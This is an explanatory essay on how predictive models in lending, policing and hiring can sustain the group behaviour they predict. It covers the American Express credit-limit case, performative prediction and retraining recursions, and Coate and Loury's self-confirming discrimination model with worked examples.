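# Feedback loops by which predictive models perpetuate the group behaviour they predict

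## What does it mean for a model to perpetuate the behaviour it predicts?

Lenders, police forces and online platforms use statistical models to estimate what a person will do from what similar people have done. Acting on those estimates can change people's behaviour or the records of it. A feedback loop forms when the changed records become data for the same model or its successor. Some feedback loops correct a model's mistakes, but others keep a prediction accurate by sustaining the conditions it describes, so that a group goes on defaulting, or appearing in crime records, partly because someone acted on a prediction that it would.

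In October 2008, Kevin Johnson, a 29-year-old who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, came home from his honeymoon to find that American Express had cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. In ABC News' *Some Credit Card Companies Financially Profiling Customers* (2009), Johnson said he had never paid late and had a credit score of 764 out of 850. One reason American Express gave was that other customers who had used their cards where he recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that those places included Amazon, Wal-Mart and Starbucks. The company also cited his debt level, repayment history and length of credit history, but Johnson thought none of these justified the cut.

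American Express dropped the practice within days of the ABC broadcast. It acknowledged to ABC News (2009) that shopping patterns had been a "contributing factor" in some reductions but denied ever keeping a blacklist of merchants. A spokeswoman conceded in The New York Times' *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009) that the letters "were wrong to imply we were looking at specific merchants" and mainly cited customers' debt relative to their means. The company has never publicly explained how it used the shopping data.

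The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* later showed that the method was in use, though uncommon. It described an unnamed card issuer that judged a cardholder partly by how similar customers of the same merchants had performed. Between November 2007 and November 2009, three issuers listed a merchant's identity among their reasons for cutting the limits of 90,388 cardholders, out of about 13.8 million whom the practice could have affected. Issuers told the Federal Reserve that other measures of risk were usually decisive.

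The shops in Johnson's case served as a group proxy, a feature that predicts a person's behaviour from that of similar people. A shop helps a lender predict default only because its customers may resemble one another in ways the lender cannot see directly, such as how secure their jobs are, and not because shopping there makes anyone default. A group proxy can therefore be right on average but wrong about an individual. Two years after the letter, Johnson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he had no credit card debt.

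The cuts would create a feedback loop only if they made customers of those shops repay worse, or changed what American Express recorded about them, and the result reached a later version of the model. This could plausibly happen, because a lower limit raises the share of available credit that a person is using, which can lower their credit score, as The New York Times pointed out. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that most limit cuts in the Great Recession and at the start of the pandemic were not linked to a recent missed payment, and that the share of credit in use rose steeply as a result, according to *CFPB Issues Report Exploring Impact of Credit Card Line Decreases* (2022). But neither the reporters nor the Federal Reserve's staff measured whether the cuts made Johnson's fellow shoppers repay worse, and American Express soon took the variable out of its model, so the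 case documents the use of a group proxy but does not prove a feedback loop.

### The cycle, step by step

A hypothetical lender charges everyone the same interest and finds that 15% of borrowers in one postcode default, against 8% elsewhere. It fits a model to these data, and the model predicts a 15% risk for each new applicant from the postcode. The lender then adds a surcharge to the interest of anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%. The surcharge makes the monthly payments harder to meet, and 20% of borrowers in the postcode now default. At the end of the year the lender retrains the model, fitting it again on data gathered while the earlier version was in use, and the predicted risk rises to 20%. The surcharge stays and 20% default again, so the prediction appears very accurate.

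This is a behaviour loop because the lender's decisions change what people do, making the predicted behaviour more common. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) opens its review of the field with the same mechanism, in which a high interest rate causes the default it was meant to cover. The size of the effect among real borrowers has to be measured, and the numbers above are not evidence of it.

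In a recording loop, by contrast, a model's decisions change which events are recorded without changing how people behave. Suppose two districts each have 100 thefts a month, and officers witness 30 in the district with more patrols and 10 in the other. The police record then shows three times as much theft in the first district. A model fitted to that record sends more patrols there again, and next month's record looks the same.

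Strictly speaking, only a behaviour loop perpetuates behaviour, while a recording loop perpetuates a belief about behaviour, which can do just as much damage to the people who live under it. A survey of theft victims would show similar levels of theft in the two districts and so reveal that the record is misleading, whereas any accurate count of the lender's defaults would come to 20%. Real systems can contain both loops, since patrols may deter some thefts while causing more of the rest to be recorded.

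Retraining does not by itself create a feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model only has a memory if it takes in new data regardless of anyone's decisions, as a weather model does when it is retrained every month on last month's weather.

Both kinds of loop also differ from bias that a model inherits from old data. If officers watched one district more closely than others for decades before anyone built a model, a model fitted to their arrests will overstate crime there from its first day, even if nobody uses its forecasts. In other cases the old data are accurate about an unfair world, as when a group really does repay loans less often because earlier lenders treated it badly. Pagan and colleagues call this historical bias. The model has not yet influenced anything in either case. A loop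 begins when decisions based on the model reinforce the pattern. From then on, correcting the old data once is not enough, because the system keeps producing new data with the same fault.

### Five types of loop

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the loops into five types by the part of the process that a decision changes. These types can be divided fairly cleanly into recording loops and behaviour loops, although the review does not make that distinction.

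| Type | What the decision changes | Example | Kind of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who remains in the pool of people the system deals with | Non-native speakers give up on voice assistants that misunderstand them | Recording |
| ML model | Which outcomes enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only from the borrowers it approved | Recording |
| Feature | The measurements that the model takes as inputs | A user's viewing time depends on which videos the platform offered | Usually recording |
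| Individual | The person's actual traits or opinions | Recommended news shifts a reader's views | Behaviour |
| Outcome | The outcome itself, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Behaviour |

The feature loop is hard to classify. When a borrower repays a loan and their credit score rises, their underlying ability to pay may not have changed. But if other lenders then offer cheaper credit because of the new score, and repayment becomes easier, the recording loop has become a behaviour loop. The sampling loop counts as a recording loop even though people who abandon a product have changed their behaviour, because the loop changes who supplies data, and the behaviour the model is meant to predict can stay the same.

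The types of feedback loop matter because they have different effects. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system, software that chooses which items to show a user, with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling version, users who received no recommendation left, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. The group with less initial interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature version, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and feedback from accurate new observations removed the error almost entirely. The simulation used a toy platform with rules that the researchers chose, but it is enough to show that feedback loops do not always increase bias.

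### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The idea behind the behaviour loop is older than machine learning. It takes its usual name from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that evokes new behaviour that makes it true.

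Merton was mainly concerned with beliefs about groups. White trade unionists, he wrote, kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion from the unions, and from many jobs, left those workers with few openings other than the ones that strikes created. When some took them, the unionists saw this as confirmation of their view. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. He gave no figures, and other things changed in those decades too, but this is the right sort of evidence because the predicted behaviour went away when the decision changed.

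Later writers use "self-fulfilling" more broadly than Merton did, for any prediction that helps bring about the predicted outcome, whether or not it was false to begin with. The hypothetical lender's first estimate of 15% was correct under the old terms, and the surcharge caused only the further five percentage points.

The opposite case is a self-defeating prediction, which helps to prevent the outcome it predicts. Merton mentioned it in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on performativity (the influence of a deployed prediction on the outcomes or data it is about), gives the example of drivers who clog a route by all following a forecast that it will be the fastest. Often people make such predictions in order to prevent the outcome. A hospital, for example, may flag patients who are likely to need readmission so that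 it can care for them well enough to keep them at home.

Sometimes no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a stylised case in which a government imposes social distancing if, and only if, the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing always works, and its absence always leads to many cases. A forecast of 80% therefore leads to few cases, a forecast of 30% leads to many, and no probability matches the outcome that follows from announcing it. The solution is to issue two forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. In Merton's bank example, two opposite forecasts can both be correct. "The bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" each come true if depositors believe them, so correctness alone does not determine which forecast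 to make.

Merton observed that a forecaster whose prediction fulfils itself will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. He called the result "a reign of error". Philosophers have since argued that self-fulfilling predictions can suppress the error signals that would reveal a faulty model. Suppose a software fault makes a lender's risk scores no better than random numbers. If the lender only files the scores, it will find a year later that high-scoring borrowers defaulted no more often than anyone else, and it will look for the fault. If it charges high scorers more, the extra expense may well cause them to default more often. The lender then has no reason to look for a fault, and some reason to rely on the scores more heavily the next year. A self-defeating prediction is easier to detect, because people notice when forecasts fail.

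The argument correctly shows that checking forecasts against outcomes can miss this kind of fault, but it doesn't establish how often real systems have it. The check can still reveal the fault if the surcharge has only a slight effect, because most of the scrambled scores will then look wrong.

### Why a good accuracy score cannot settle the question

The accuracy measure closest to the issue is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a lender gives a group of borrowers a 20% risk and 20% of them default, the model is calibrated for that group. In symbols, with f(X) for the predicted probability and Y equal to 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not, a model is calibrated if

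E[Y | f(X) = a] = a

for every value a that the model produces. The definition compares forecasts with what happened under the decisions that people actually took. It contains nothing about what would have happened under other decisions.

After retraining, the invented lender's model predicts that 20% of borrowers in the postcode will default, and 20% do, so its calibration there is perfect. It would be just as perfect if borrowers there had always defaulted at 20% and the surcharge made no difference. Perfect calibration is therefore consistent with both a behaviour loop, as in the first case, and an accurate forecast of an independent fact, as in the second.

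A loss of calibration can be a clue that a model is changing outcomes, but only when the model is first used. When the lender first applied the surcharge, the model predicted a default rate of 15% and the actual rate was 20%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for medical models. If a model is calibrated on historical data and remains calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, then either the treatments did not change or they changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, a model that changes outcomes must lose calibration at first. However, a recession would produce the same gap between predicted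 and actual defaults, and the usual response to such a gap is to retrain the model, which closes the gap and removes the clue.

A harmful model can also score well on other accuracy measures, such as discrimination. In the statistical sense, this is a model's ability to give higher risks to people who go on to have the outcome than to people who do not. van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare patients needless radiotherapy. The centre predicts survival from tumour growth rate and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped. They die sooner, the gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model's discrimination stays the same or improves. In the researchers' simulations,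 some harmful policies raised the standard measure of discrimination, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by more than 0.1, while some policies that helped patients made the model look worse.

To distinguish a feedback loop from a forecast that would have been right anyway, an investigator needs some evidence of what the same people would have done, or what the records would have shown, if the lender, the police or the doctors had decided differently.

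## Where does repeated retraining end up?

In the postcode example, the lender's predicted risk settled at 20% after only one round of retraining. Other loops take many rounds to settle, and some never settle.

Long before anyone retrained a model, economists asked whether a forecast can still be right if people react to it. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it was about. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the argument with a drawing in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The horizontal axis of a square shows the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the resulting outcome. An unbroken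 line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. The argument does not show whether retraining will lead to that point.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the question into machine learning. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that arise once someone acts on that model's predictions. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model predicts a single data point z. Ordinary training picks the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed set of data. When the data depend on θ, there are two different things to aim for:

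Performatively stable: θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θ_PS)

Performatively optimal: θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θ)

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce. A lender can check stability by refitting its model on current data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because current data do not show how borrowers would behave under another model.

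A stable model is therefore not necessarily a good one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) compare such a model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and learns little from it about whether their opinion is sound.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose a visible mark raises the chance of heads from 50% to 60%, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises it by another 0.3 points. The stable model predicts about 64% for a marked coin, which matches the share that then land heads. The optimal model predicts 75%, although only 67.5% of marked coins then land heads. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because the exaggerated prediction pushes the outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering,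 as opposed to learning, which reduces loss by fitting the data as they are. An optimal model is not necessarily good for the people concerned either, since a lender could improve its accuracy by making defaults more certain.

When a model has little influence on the data, the difference between stable and optimal models may not matter much. Perdomo and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between them, and this limit shrinks as the influence weakens. But Miller and colleagues showed that the limit can be too loose to be useful. They constructed a problem with a well-behaved loss function in which retraining converges on the only stable model, but that model has the highest loss of any model when each is evaluated on the data it produces.

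Calibration does not protect against this. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that one can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however they influence outcomes, if the predictions can include some randomness. That is a strong answer to Morgenstern, but the paper also shows that such predictions can be worthless. In its example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but explains none of the variation in outcomes. A forecast of 0% would be off by only one point, and the event would almost certainly not happen.

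### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. For the loss function, γ measures how sharply it curves upwards around the best fit, and β measures how much a change in the data can shift its slope. This β is unrelated to the feedback strength b used below. Retraining converges if changing the model changes the data only a little, compared with how sharply the loss rises away from the best fit. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less.

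If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one counterexample from the same paper, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, for the same reason that no single forecast worked in the social-distancing case. Any decision based on a cut-off can make outcomes jump like this, and such decisions are common. For example, doctors treat patients above a certain risk, and schools give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

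Strong influence also makes stable models hard to find by any other method. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once ε exceeds γ/β by even a small margin, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and computer scientists doubt that an efficient algorithm for finding one in every game exists. The result holds even for squared error and for data that shift linearly with the model, although the hard cases involve many parameters, each confined to a fixed range.

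Two results are more encouraging. Farina and Perdomo showed that an institution can always reach stability if it draws a model at random from a suitable set each time it makes a prediction. Stability here means that no single model would do better on the pooled data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) covers the case where some of the data come from a source the model does not affect. If that source supplies half of the data, the model's influence on the other half can be twice as strong before convergence is no longer guaranteed. But the outside source may also drift, as when a recession raises defaults everywhere, and the point that retraining is approaching then moves too.

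### A recursion for the end point

These theorems give conditions for settling down, but they do not say how much of the final prediction is the model's own doing. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, answers this with a simpler model. For each type of person, the average outcome is

average outcome = s + b × current prediction

The stable signal s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. For a lender, it is the default rate if the lender treated everyone as riskless. The feedback strength b is how much the outcome rises when the prediction rises by one unit. If b = 0.5, raising the predicted risk by ten percentage points raises the default rate by five.

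A model that minimises squared error predicts the average outcome in its latest data. Retraining therefore follows the rule

next prediction = s + b × current prediction

A stable prediction p has to reproduce itself, so p = s + bp, which gives

p = s/(1 − b)

Subtracting the equation for p from the rule shows how the model gets there:

next prediction − p = b × (current prediction − p)

If b is between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the prediction's distance from p by b, so the prediction approaches p from any starting point. This agrees with the general theorem. For a single predicted probability and squared error, ε equals b and γ/β equals 1, so the theorem's condition becomes b < 1.

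The table applies the formula to three invented groups of borrowers.

| Group | s | b | Prediction settles at | Part caused by the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the lender's first prediction for group A is 0.10, retraining moves it to 0.15, then 0.175, then 0.1875, and eventually to 0.20. At that point 20% of the group default and the model is perfectly calibrated, although the prediction causes half of the defaults. A lender that began with a baseless prediction of 0.60 would move to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 and also end up at 0.20. In this case the loop removes the original mistake but keeps the group's default rate at twice what it would otherwise be.

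The prediction of 0.20 is stable but not optimal. If the model predicted zero risk for everyone in group A, it would be wrong about the 10% who then default, but its mean squared error would be 0.10 instead of 0.16, and half as many people would default. Retraining would undo this improvement, because the next refit would replace the zero with 0.10 and the predictions would rise again toward 0.20.

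Groups A and B differ by two percentage points in their stable signals and by four in their final predictions. The loop has doubled the gap, but B's risk is still 1.2 times A's. Anyone who judges the lender by the ratio between groups will see no change, but if the lender adds a surcharge proportional to predicted risk, the difference between the groups' surcharges will double.

Groups A and C have the same stable signal, but C reacts more strongly to its treatment, perhaps because its members have smaller savings and the same surcharge pushes more of them into default. This difference alone makes C's prediction settle at 0.50 and A's at 0.20. The process is also slow. With annual retraining from a first prediction of 0.10, C's prediction would reach 0.37 after five years and 0.46 after ten. An analyst who didn't know about the loop could easily think the group was in steady decline.

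Group C also shows how bad a calibrated model can be. A prediction of 0.50 has a mean squared error of 0.25, the highest of any single prediction for this group. Predicting zero would reduce the error to 0.10, with 10% of the group defaulting. Predicting certain default would also reduce it to 0.10, but 90% would default, so squared error alone gives no basis for choosing between these two policies.

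### Feedback of one or more

When b reaches 1, no stable prediction exists. With s = 0.10, the prediction rises by ten points every round, from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30 and so on. With b = 2, it goes from 0.10 to 0.30 to 0.70, and the next step would exceed 1. When b is above 1, the formula s/(1 − b) gives a negative number, and retraining moves the prediction away from it. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, the straight-line rule would stop holding before the prediction got that high, perhaps with everyone predicted to default and everyone defaulting.

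Self-defeating predictions correspond to a negative b. The predictions then overshoot in alternate directions, and they settle only if b is above −1.

Hardt's remedy for strong positive feedback is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that modellers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. In place of the squared error alone, the lender minimises the squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction. The rule becomes

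next prediction = (s + b × current prediction)/(1 + δ)

This converges whenever b is positive and less than 1 + δ, and the limit is s/(1 + δ − b). Any positive b therefore allows convergence if δ is large enough. With s = 0.10, b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the prediction settles at 0.20.

The penalty worsens calibration. At that point the default rate is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.40, twice what the model predicts. In general the observed rate is 1 + δ times the prediction. A lender that scaled its predictions up to correct the shortfall would cancel the penalty and restart the spiral. A heavier penalty helps borrowers more, since lower predictions bring lower surcharges. With δ = 9, the model predicts a default rate of about 1.2% and about 12% of borrowers default, but the lender may have little use for such a forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that extra regularisation can be destructive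 because it may remove the meaningful stable points. Pulling predictions towards zero favours borrowers when the model predicts default, but the same penalty would pull a model of repayment towards predicting that nobody repays.

### The optimistic reading and its limits

Hardt concludes from these results that retraining can recover an item's quality even when the model's own ranking strongly influences clicks. Suppose a click on a platform depends 90% on how the model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. In the recursion, s is 0.1 × quality and b is 0.9, so the limit is 0.1 × quality/(1 − 0.9), which equals quality. The platform's early errors shrink by a tenth each round, so about nine-tenths of the initial error is gone after 22 rounds. With other weights, or with regularisation, the absolute numbers are wrong, but the ranking of items still follows the stable signal. For platforms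 that need only a ranking, Hardt proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also works, however strong the positive feedback.

Feedback therefore does not always entrench what a model first predicted. An error with no underlying difference behind it fades unless something other than retraining sustains it. This is less reassuring for borrowers than for videos, because "stable" means only that the signal does not depend on the model, and the signal may not be innate, permanent or fair. Group B's extra two points of risk might themselves reflect historical bias, and retraining would accurately detect that difference and then double it. The signal s may also change. If years of surcharges drain a group's savings, its default rate would stay high for some time after the lender dropped the surcharge, so s would include the model's past effects.

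The ranking survives only if b is the same for everyone. Hardt's equations allow b to vary, and the limit for each type of person is then its own s/(1 − b). Hardt notes that these limits need not line up with the stable signal. For example, group B has a higher underlying risk than group C, 0.12 against 0.10, but C ends with more than twice B's predicted risk. The theorem that extends the rescaling method to uneven feedback does not cover this case, because it assumes that feedback leaves the direction of the stable signal unchanged. A lender would have to know b for each group before relying on the optimistic reading. Hardt shows how to estimate b from successive models, assuming nothing else is changing.

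*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two groups that respond differently to a model. Both groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the people who start above 0.5 are truly qualified. One group has far more means to inflate its scores. Retraining raises the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.625 to compensate, and it stays there. Every member of the group with more means then gets the right decision, but only 88% of the other group do, because nearly a quarter of its qualified members fail.

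Hardt's proof also assumes that every type of person keeps appearing in the data, whichever model is in use. The proportions can change by any amount, since the recursion runs separately for each type. But if a type vanishes, no new outcomes arrive to correct its prediction. Retraining lowered the lender's prediction for group A from 0.60 to 0.20 only because the lender kept lending to the group. If it had refused everyone with a prediction above 0.30, the prediction for group A would have stayed at 0.60 indefinitely. The recursion also assumes unlimited data, whereas a handful of cases per round would give a noisy estimate.

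A sampling loop, in which people choose to leave, can also remove a group from the data. In another example from Jin and colleagues, a system must make the same prediction for everyone, but the correct answer is 1 for 70% of users and 0 for the other 30%. The group with the larger errors loses members. The system predicts the average, which starts closer to the majority's answer, so the minority shrinks and the average moves closer still. Retraining converges on a stable model that is perfectly accurate for the remaining users, all of whom belong to the majority. The researchers chose the rule by which users leave, so the example can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but it fully meets the definition of performative stability.

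Finally, the recursion assumes that outcomes respond linearly to predictions. A line with a slope other than 1 crosses the diagonal of Simon's square exactly once, so the starting prediction doesn't affect the end point. A response with a bend or a step can cross the diagonal several times. Two groups with the same s and the same reactions could then settle at different predictions because their initial predictions differed.

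## Can accurate predictions keep two identical groups apart?

Economists described such a case in the early 1970s, when they asked why employers with no dislike of a group might still treat it worse. Statistical discrimination, as they call it, means using a visible trait, such as race or sex, as a stand-in for something the decision-maker cannot see, such as skill. Fang and Moro (2010) point out in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that the two founding papers explain it differently. Edmund Phelps assumed that the groups already differ, either in average skill or in how well tests measure it. Kenneth Arrow argued in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971) that employers' beliefs could make identical groups different.

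Arrow's mechanism works through wages. Suppose an employer must spend 10 to find out whether a worker is skilled, and a skilled worker produces 100. The employer has to recover the cost of all its tests from the skilled workers it finds. If half of one group is skilled, finding a skilled worker takes two tests on average, and competition between employers sets the skilled wage at 80. If only a fifth of another group is skilled, it takes five tests on average and the wage is 50. The lower wage gives people in the second group less reason to learn the skill, so fewer of them do, and the employers' low estimate stays correct.

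Paying two groups differently for the same work is illegal in many countries and fairly easy to detect. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) therefore assumes equal pay within each job and lets employers choose who gets the better job. The employer in this model combines a noisy test result with a group average to make a yes-or-no decision, much as a lender does with a risk model.

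### Two accurate beliefs

Suppose an employer hires people from the east and west sides of a city for skilled jobs. Before applying, people decide whether to take a course that qualifies them. The employer cannot see who took it, but knows the share of people on each side who are qualified and gives everyone a test. Qualified people pass with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.4. The employer gains 2 from hiring a qualified person and loses 3 from hiring an unqualified one, so it hires only people who are at least 60% likely to be qualified.

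The two sides are identical. On each, 30% of people would take the course regardless, another 30% would take it only if it improved their chances of getting the job, and the remaining 40% find it too expensive either way. If π is the share of a group that is qualified, Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who passes is qualified:

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.4(1 − π))

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the employer believes is qualified | 60% | 30% |
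| Chance that a person who passes is qualified | 77% | 49% |
| Employer's decision on people who pass | Accept | Reject |
| Chance of the job with the course | 90% | 0% |
| Chance of the job without the course | 40% | 0% |
| Share that qualifies | 60% | 30% |

The employer's predictions about both sides are perfectly calibrated and performatively stable. Yet 27 of every 100 people on the east side are qualified and pass the test but still do not get the job. They differ from their counterparts on the west side only in what the employer believes about their neighbours.

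The tipping point is a belief that 40% of a group is qualified. Above it, the employer accepts those who pass, and 60% of the group then qualifies. Below it, the employer accepts nobody, and 30% qualifies. An employer that began with guesses of 45% for the west and 35% for the east, perhaps from small samples, would reach 60% and 30% after one round. Retraining gradually removed a baseless difference between groups in Hardt's recursion, but here it makes the difference larger and permanent, because the share that qualifies jumps from 30% to 60% when the employer's belief crosses the tipping point.

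The employer hires no east-siders, so it needs an outside source, such as course records, to know that 30% of them are qualified. If its belief about them were false, it could not correct the mistake from its own staff records. Lenders have the same problem with the people they refuse.

Coate and Loury's general model replaces the pass-or-fail test with a score and lets the cost of qualifying vary from person to person. Employers set a pass mark s(π), which is lower when they believe that more of the group is qualified. F_q and F_u are the chances that a qualified and an unqualified person score below that mark, ω is the value of the job to the worker, and G(c) is the share of people who can qualify at a cost of c or less. A belief is self-confirming if

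π = G(ω × [F_u(s(π)) − F_q(s(π))])

The term in square brackets is how much qualifying improves a person's chance of getting the job. Two identical groups can keep qualifying at different rates only if this equation has more than one solution. Coate and Loury check which solutions would survive small errors by using the share that qualifies as the employers' next belief, which is the same procedure as retraining.

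The low belief about applicants from the east is bad for the employer too. For every 100 applicants from the west, it hires 54 qualified people and 16 unqualified ones, for a net gain of 60, while it gains nothing from the east. But in Coate and Loury's model, employers can fix this only by changing together. People choose whether to qualify before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's leniency barely affects their decision. An employer dealing only with its own workforce could fix the problem by trying different standards, if it understood what was happening. A dominant lender or platform may be in a similar position.

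### Why effort pays less when the group counts for more

On the east side, the employer's low opinion of the group completely cancels the reward for qualifying. Phelps's model shows a milder version of the same effect. With normally distributed skill and test errors, the best prediction of someone's skill is a weighted average:

prediction = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of skill within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test error. The noisier the test, the more a rational employer relies on the group.

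If w is 0.8, someone who raises their own score by 10 points raises their prediction by 8. If w is 0.3, their prediction rises by only 3. Their effort also raises the group average, but in a group of 10,000 this adds just 0.0007 points to each member's prediction. Nearly all of that benefit goes to other people, so it gives the individual almost no reason to make the effort.

Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz built on this in 1983. In their model, as Fang and Moro explain, people invest in their skills in proportion to w, the weight given to an individual's test result, so a group with noisier tests invests less even if its members are just as talented. Decision-makers have most reason to use a group proxy when they know little about individuals, which is also when individuals gain least from improving. For example, Kevin Johnson could pay American Express on time every month without changing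 how other customers of the same shops had paid.

This argument applies only when people can change their behaviour and have some idea of how others will judge them. Cardholders who did not know that their choice of shops mattered could not have responded to it. The argument is more plausible for schooling or training, where people can see whether others like them get jobs. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) applies it to machine learning. In each round of its model, new people decide whether to invest in qualifications and an institution updates its classifier. If the classifier often misses qualified people from one group, fewer people in that group have a reason to invest in later rounds.

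### Cashiers and biased managers

In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2017), Glover, Pallais and Pariente measured how managers' bias affects people who already have a job. They followed 204 new cashiers over 4,371 scheduled working days in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so they used names to identify cashiers of North African or sub-Saharan African origin, who made up 28% of the group. A computer program set the shifts, and new cashiers could not request particular ones, so they did not choose their managers. The researchers could therefore compare the same cashier's work under different managers.

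The managers took an implicit association test, which measures whether someone sorts words faster when North African names, rather than French names, share a side of the screen with words for bad workers. When the manager on duty scored one standard deviation higher for bias, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by about one percentage point relative to other cashiers', a large increase given that the average was 1.6%. Minority cashiers also scanned 0.28 fewer items per minute, from an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. They were less likely to stay on after their shifts, and the researchers estimate that the lost hours cost them 2.5% of their pay.

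These results support a direct link between how managers treat people and how hard those people work. They do not test Coate and Loury's mechanism, in which bias discourages people from acquiring skills, because a cashier has the same skills whichever manager is on duty. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tills. But biased managers were less likely to ask minority cashiers to do the cleaning, and minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember these managers afterwards. Cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they later remembered. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority staff, who then made less effort. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because it relies on a telephone survey that only half of the workers answered.

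Average performance concealed the problem, because minority and majority cashiers did about equally well over all the days in the study. But on the roughly one in nine days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. The researchers suggest that the chain had learned to expect less from minority applicants and so hired only stronger ones. In the survey, 16% of minority workers had more than a high-school education, compared with 5% of majority workers. Such selective hiring would complete a feedback loop from treatment to performance to hiring, but the researchers did not observe the hiring decisions. The managers took the bias test an average of 17 months after the shifts, so poor performance by minority workers could have caused some of the bias. The researchers think this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

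### When the trap does not exist

Coate and Loury proved that identical groups can end up with different outcomes, but not that they usually do. Fang and Moro stress that the equation does not always have several solutions, and small changes to the example remove one of them. If unqualified people passed the test with probability 0.25 instead of 0.4, an east-sider who passed would be 61% likely to be qualified. The employer would accept them, and the east would catch up. If the course were so expensive that only 35% took it even when it led to a job, the employer would reject everyone from both sides, and the low belief would be the only one that lasted. The model also cannot explain why the employer holds the low belief about the east and not the west, so that explanation has to come from history.

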